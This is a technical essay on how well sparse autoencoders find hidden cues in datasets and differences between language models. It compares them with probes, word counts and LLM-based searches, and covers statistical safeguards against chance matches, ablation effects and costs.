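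On the other hand, researchers have good reasons to search hard for baselines. Kantamneni and Engels recall that their SAE results repeatedly looked promising until they built a strong competitor. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. When the SAE probes instead used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too. Probes can be compared by a numerical score, but there is no such score for noticing a cue, so it is harder to tell when researchers have put equal effort into the SAE and the baseline.

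Hindsight can also make SAEs look more useful than they are. Papers mostly leave out latents that led to fruitless searches, since those that led to a discovery make better examples. When researchers plant a pattern, they also know which latents to count as detecting it.

In a fair test, the searchers would not know which cues the datasets contain. One team would prepare datasets with planted or documented cues of different strengths, some subtle and some on the surface, along with clean datasets. Other teams would receive the same data, hours and computing budget, but some would have an SAE and the others would have word counts, ordinary probes and a language model. Each would submit a ranked list of suspected cues, and judges who didn't know which tools a team had used would count the correct ones and the false alarms.

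Such a test would have to be fairly large, with about 80 cues per method to distinguish one that finds 60% of cues from one that finds 80% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power). No one appears to have run anything like it.

### Two automated searches for unknown differences

The nearest published comparison concerns differences between language models rather than between classes of data. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and ran two automatic searches for systematic differences. The first adapted the search in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares how often latents are active. In the second, a language model listed the differences between answers and the researchers clustered the lists, as in one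 of the rival methods from that earlier study.

They knew the true difference in two of the three pairs, which involved one open model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice and another fine-tuned to assume that the user is female. The third pair was two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Pair of models | Found by both searches | Only by the language model | Only by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
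| Qwen 2.5 7B, with and without risky advice | harmful advice | much shorter answers; factual errors | talk of aggressive, rapid growth |
| Gemma 2 9B, with and without the assumption about gender | shorter, poorer answers | factual errors | odd placement of the end-of-text marker |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview | more tables in the preview | – | an explicit mention of more mathematical notation |

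The searches did about equally well overall. In the first pair, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens against 496. A word count would have found this difference, the most obvious one in the pair. The SAE search missed it, probably because it looks for latents that are present more often, and a short answer mainly has fewer latents of every kind.

Neither search found the assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated it in these answers. This failure matters less for datasets, where a text cue has to appear somewhere in the text.

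To score the hypotheses, a language model judged each one on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* had used the difference between the two models' rates, which equals

difference = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

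A behaviour scores 10 points if it appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from the predicted model, or if it appears on every prompt with an accuracy of only 55%. The harmful-advice hypothesis had perfect accuracy but a frequency of 3.4%, about 17 of the 500 prompts, so ranking by the difference would put it far below a harmless formatting behaviour.

The SAE's hypotheses were also more literal. For example, the language model's hypothesis was that the new Gemini used tables, while the SAE's was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. Kempf and colleagues treat greater abstraction as useful and recommend SAEs for low-level details. But when someone is checking a dataset, the important details are often low-level ones, such as full stops and trailing spaces.

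Both searches ran automatically, which removes part of the hindsight problem because nobody could steer them towards the known answer or read the results generously while searching. However, the researchers adjusted both methods while knowing two of the answers, and the scores cover only the hypotheses each search proposed, not the differences it missed. With three pairs of models, the study is good evidence against a large general advantage for the SAE but poor evidence about small ones.

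### Matches that arise by chance

An SAE with a million latents offers a million chances to match a label by accident. At a significance level of one in a thousand, about 1,000 unrelated latents would pass. The size of the best accidental match depends on the number of examples. For a latent unrelated to the label, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)]

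where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the classes. The largest of a million such values lies nearly five standard deviations above the average. With 50 examples per class, that is an AUC of about 0.78, and with 500 per class it is about 0.59. These are rough upper figures, because latents overlap and most are inactive on most texts, which reduces the variation.

Chance is therefore a serious problem only in small datasets. It can't explain the AUCs of 0.76 and 0.82 for the bad grammar and full stop latents, because Kantamneni and colleagues' test sets averaged nearly 2,000 examples. The simplest safeguard is to choose the latent on one half of the data and test only that latent on the other half.

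Searching for pairs of latents is riskier. If 5,000 latents were each active in 10 of 1,000 documents, about 13 of their roughly 12.5 million pairs would share four documents by chance. Such a pair has an NPMI of 0.67, above the 0.6 that *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* gives as an example cut-off. Testing the pairs on new documents would remove these chance matches, but having a language model confirm both concepts in the same documents wouldn't, because the concepts really are there.

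Model-X knockoffs offer a more formal safeguard. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE latents for the sentiment of film reviews. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that is correlated with the other latents in the same way as the original but has no connection to the label. A LASSO-style classifier then trains on the originals and the copies together, and each latent gets the score

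W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

A latent that predicts nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. The method picks the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate on average.

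Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, 4,096 sentences and a q of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.158, the method kept 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have had scores of −0.158 or lower, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over 0.1.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. It assumes that the copies imitate the latents' distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, whereas SAE latents are usually zero with occasional large values. There were also too few sentences to run the calculation on all 32,768 latents, so it covered only the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter favours common latents, yet the latent with the third-highest score was active on only 5% of inputs. The filter could easily have removed a rare but revealing cue among the 98% of latents it discarded.

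Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the examined latents are noise or spurious correlations is too strong, because a latent can also fail the knockoff test by repeating information that another latent supplies. "Spurious" here means a match that arises by chance. The full stops in ChatGPT's texts were a real pattern in the data, so a latent for them could pass the test with a high score.

A fixed dictionary makes false discoveries easier to control. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which brings SAEs to social science, treats training the SAE on outside text as the step that generates hypotheses. The full list of hypotheses therefore exists before anyone looks at the new data, so the researcher knows how many tests to correct for. If a language model instead reads the data and suggests ten patterns, the researcher doesn't know how many others it passed over. Testing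 the suggested patterns on fresh data also solves this problem, if there is enough of it.

A latent can also match a label reliably without corresponding to a concept that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some parts were random and frozen. The partly random versions matched the trained ones on reconstruction, interpretability, probing with a few latents, and causal editing. The paper presents this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. The result may even help someone who only wants to check a dataset, because a readable latent can point to a real cue in the data whether or not the model uses the corresponding concept. If so, a dictionary that takes much less compute to train might be enough.

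### Finding a latent and predicting the effect of removing it

Even a genuine match doesn't show what ablating the latent will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) studies this gap. People usually find latents using scores that describe how activations vary with a label or an output, such as correlations, differences between class averages, or a probe's weights. They then use the latents to change a model, which requires knowing how the model responds to an edit.

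Suppose a snow latent and a cold-weather latent always have the same activation, and a classifier uses only the cold-weather latent. The snow latent predicts the output perfectly, but ablating it changes nothing. More data of the same kind would not reveal this, because the two activations would still be identical. Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Any model can be given an extra term that is zero for every activation in the data but grows in a direction in which the data do not vary. The new model fits the data equally well, but an edit in that direction can have any effect.

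Their alternative is the attribution of an edit:

α = average over prompts of (edit · gradient of the output)

The gradient is the slope of the output at the current activations. Marks and colleagues used this slope in SHIFT to estimate the effect of setting a latent to zero, then refined the estimate with integrated gradients.

Guo and colleagues tested four models, including Gemma-2-9B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked latent by a statistical discovery score barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but it agrees with the overall results. For latents found with the same score, the median attribution was 3 to 5% of the size of the probe's weight.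 When they ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

The probe's figures look worse than guessing partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any latent active only on earlier tokens. The gradient method was accurate for small edits and usually remained accurate for edits the size of a latent's highest observed activation, but it failed for most latents at five times that size.

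This result matters less for inspecting a dataset than for removing a cue. Someone inspecting a dataset wants to know what is associated with the label, and the difference between class averages measures that. Guo and colleagues agree that such scores remain useful for finding candidates. Removing a cue requires knowing the effect of the edit. The automated versions of SHIFT avoid most of the problem because their linear classifier takes the edited layer as its input. The problem is greater when an edit passes through the rest of a language model, as when someone ablates a latent to change what the model writes.

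### What each route costs

Training an SAE is worthwhile only if many people or projects use it. Marks and colleagues trained the SAEs for their smallest model on about 2 billion tokens. A dataset of 1,000 texts with 500 tokens each is 4,000 times smaller, so training an SAE just to check it isn't worthwhile. Smith and colleagues describe training as a major up-front cost. They found that fine-tuning an existing SAE on a little chat data worked about as well as training one from scratch on chat data, and they want to see whether other ways of grouping features could work similarly well at lower cost.

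With a public SAE, most of the work is already done. The SAE used in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* came with 61,521 feature descriptions. But users inherit the gaps in its dictionary and any limits of the service that provides it. In that paper, each text had to be shorter than 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Cost before the first dataset | Cost for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| New SAE | training on a very large body of text, then describing the latents | one pass through the model |
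| Public SAE | none for the user | one pass through the model, then checking the top descriptions |
| Ordinary probe read on general text | one pass over a few million tokens | one pass through the model and a quick regression |
| Language model | none | reading the texts again for each new question |
| Word and token counts | none | almost nothing |

An SAE checks every text for all the described concepts in a single pass. A language model would have to make about 61.5 million judgements to do the same for 1,000 texts. In practice, a language model suggests perhaps ten possible cues and checks each one on every text, which takes 10,000 judgements. The SAE's broad coverage is therefore worthwhile only when the cue isn't among those a language model would suggest.

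Reuse matters more, as the comparison of one chatbot with nine others showed. To find what is distinctive about each of ten collections, the SAE processes each collection once, whereas a language model that compares each one with the other nine reads the equivalent of 100 collections. Reuse doesn't help when there is only one labelled dataset and one question.

Human time is harder to estimate, and Kantamneni and Engels don't say how many hours the SAE saved them. Part of the saving came from Neuronpedia, and someone could in principle build a similar website for ordinary probes. The search for correlated latents still needs a person to go through the top pairs, read the texts where both latents are active and decide which pairs matter.

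Kempf and colleagues expect both kinds of search to improve as language models do. Having a model read the data directly will probably improve more, because a stronger model can notice new patterns in the data, but it can only write better descriptions for a dictionary that is already fixed.
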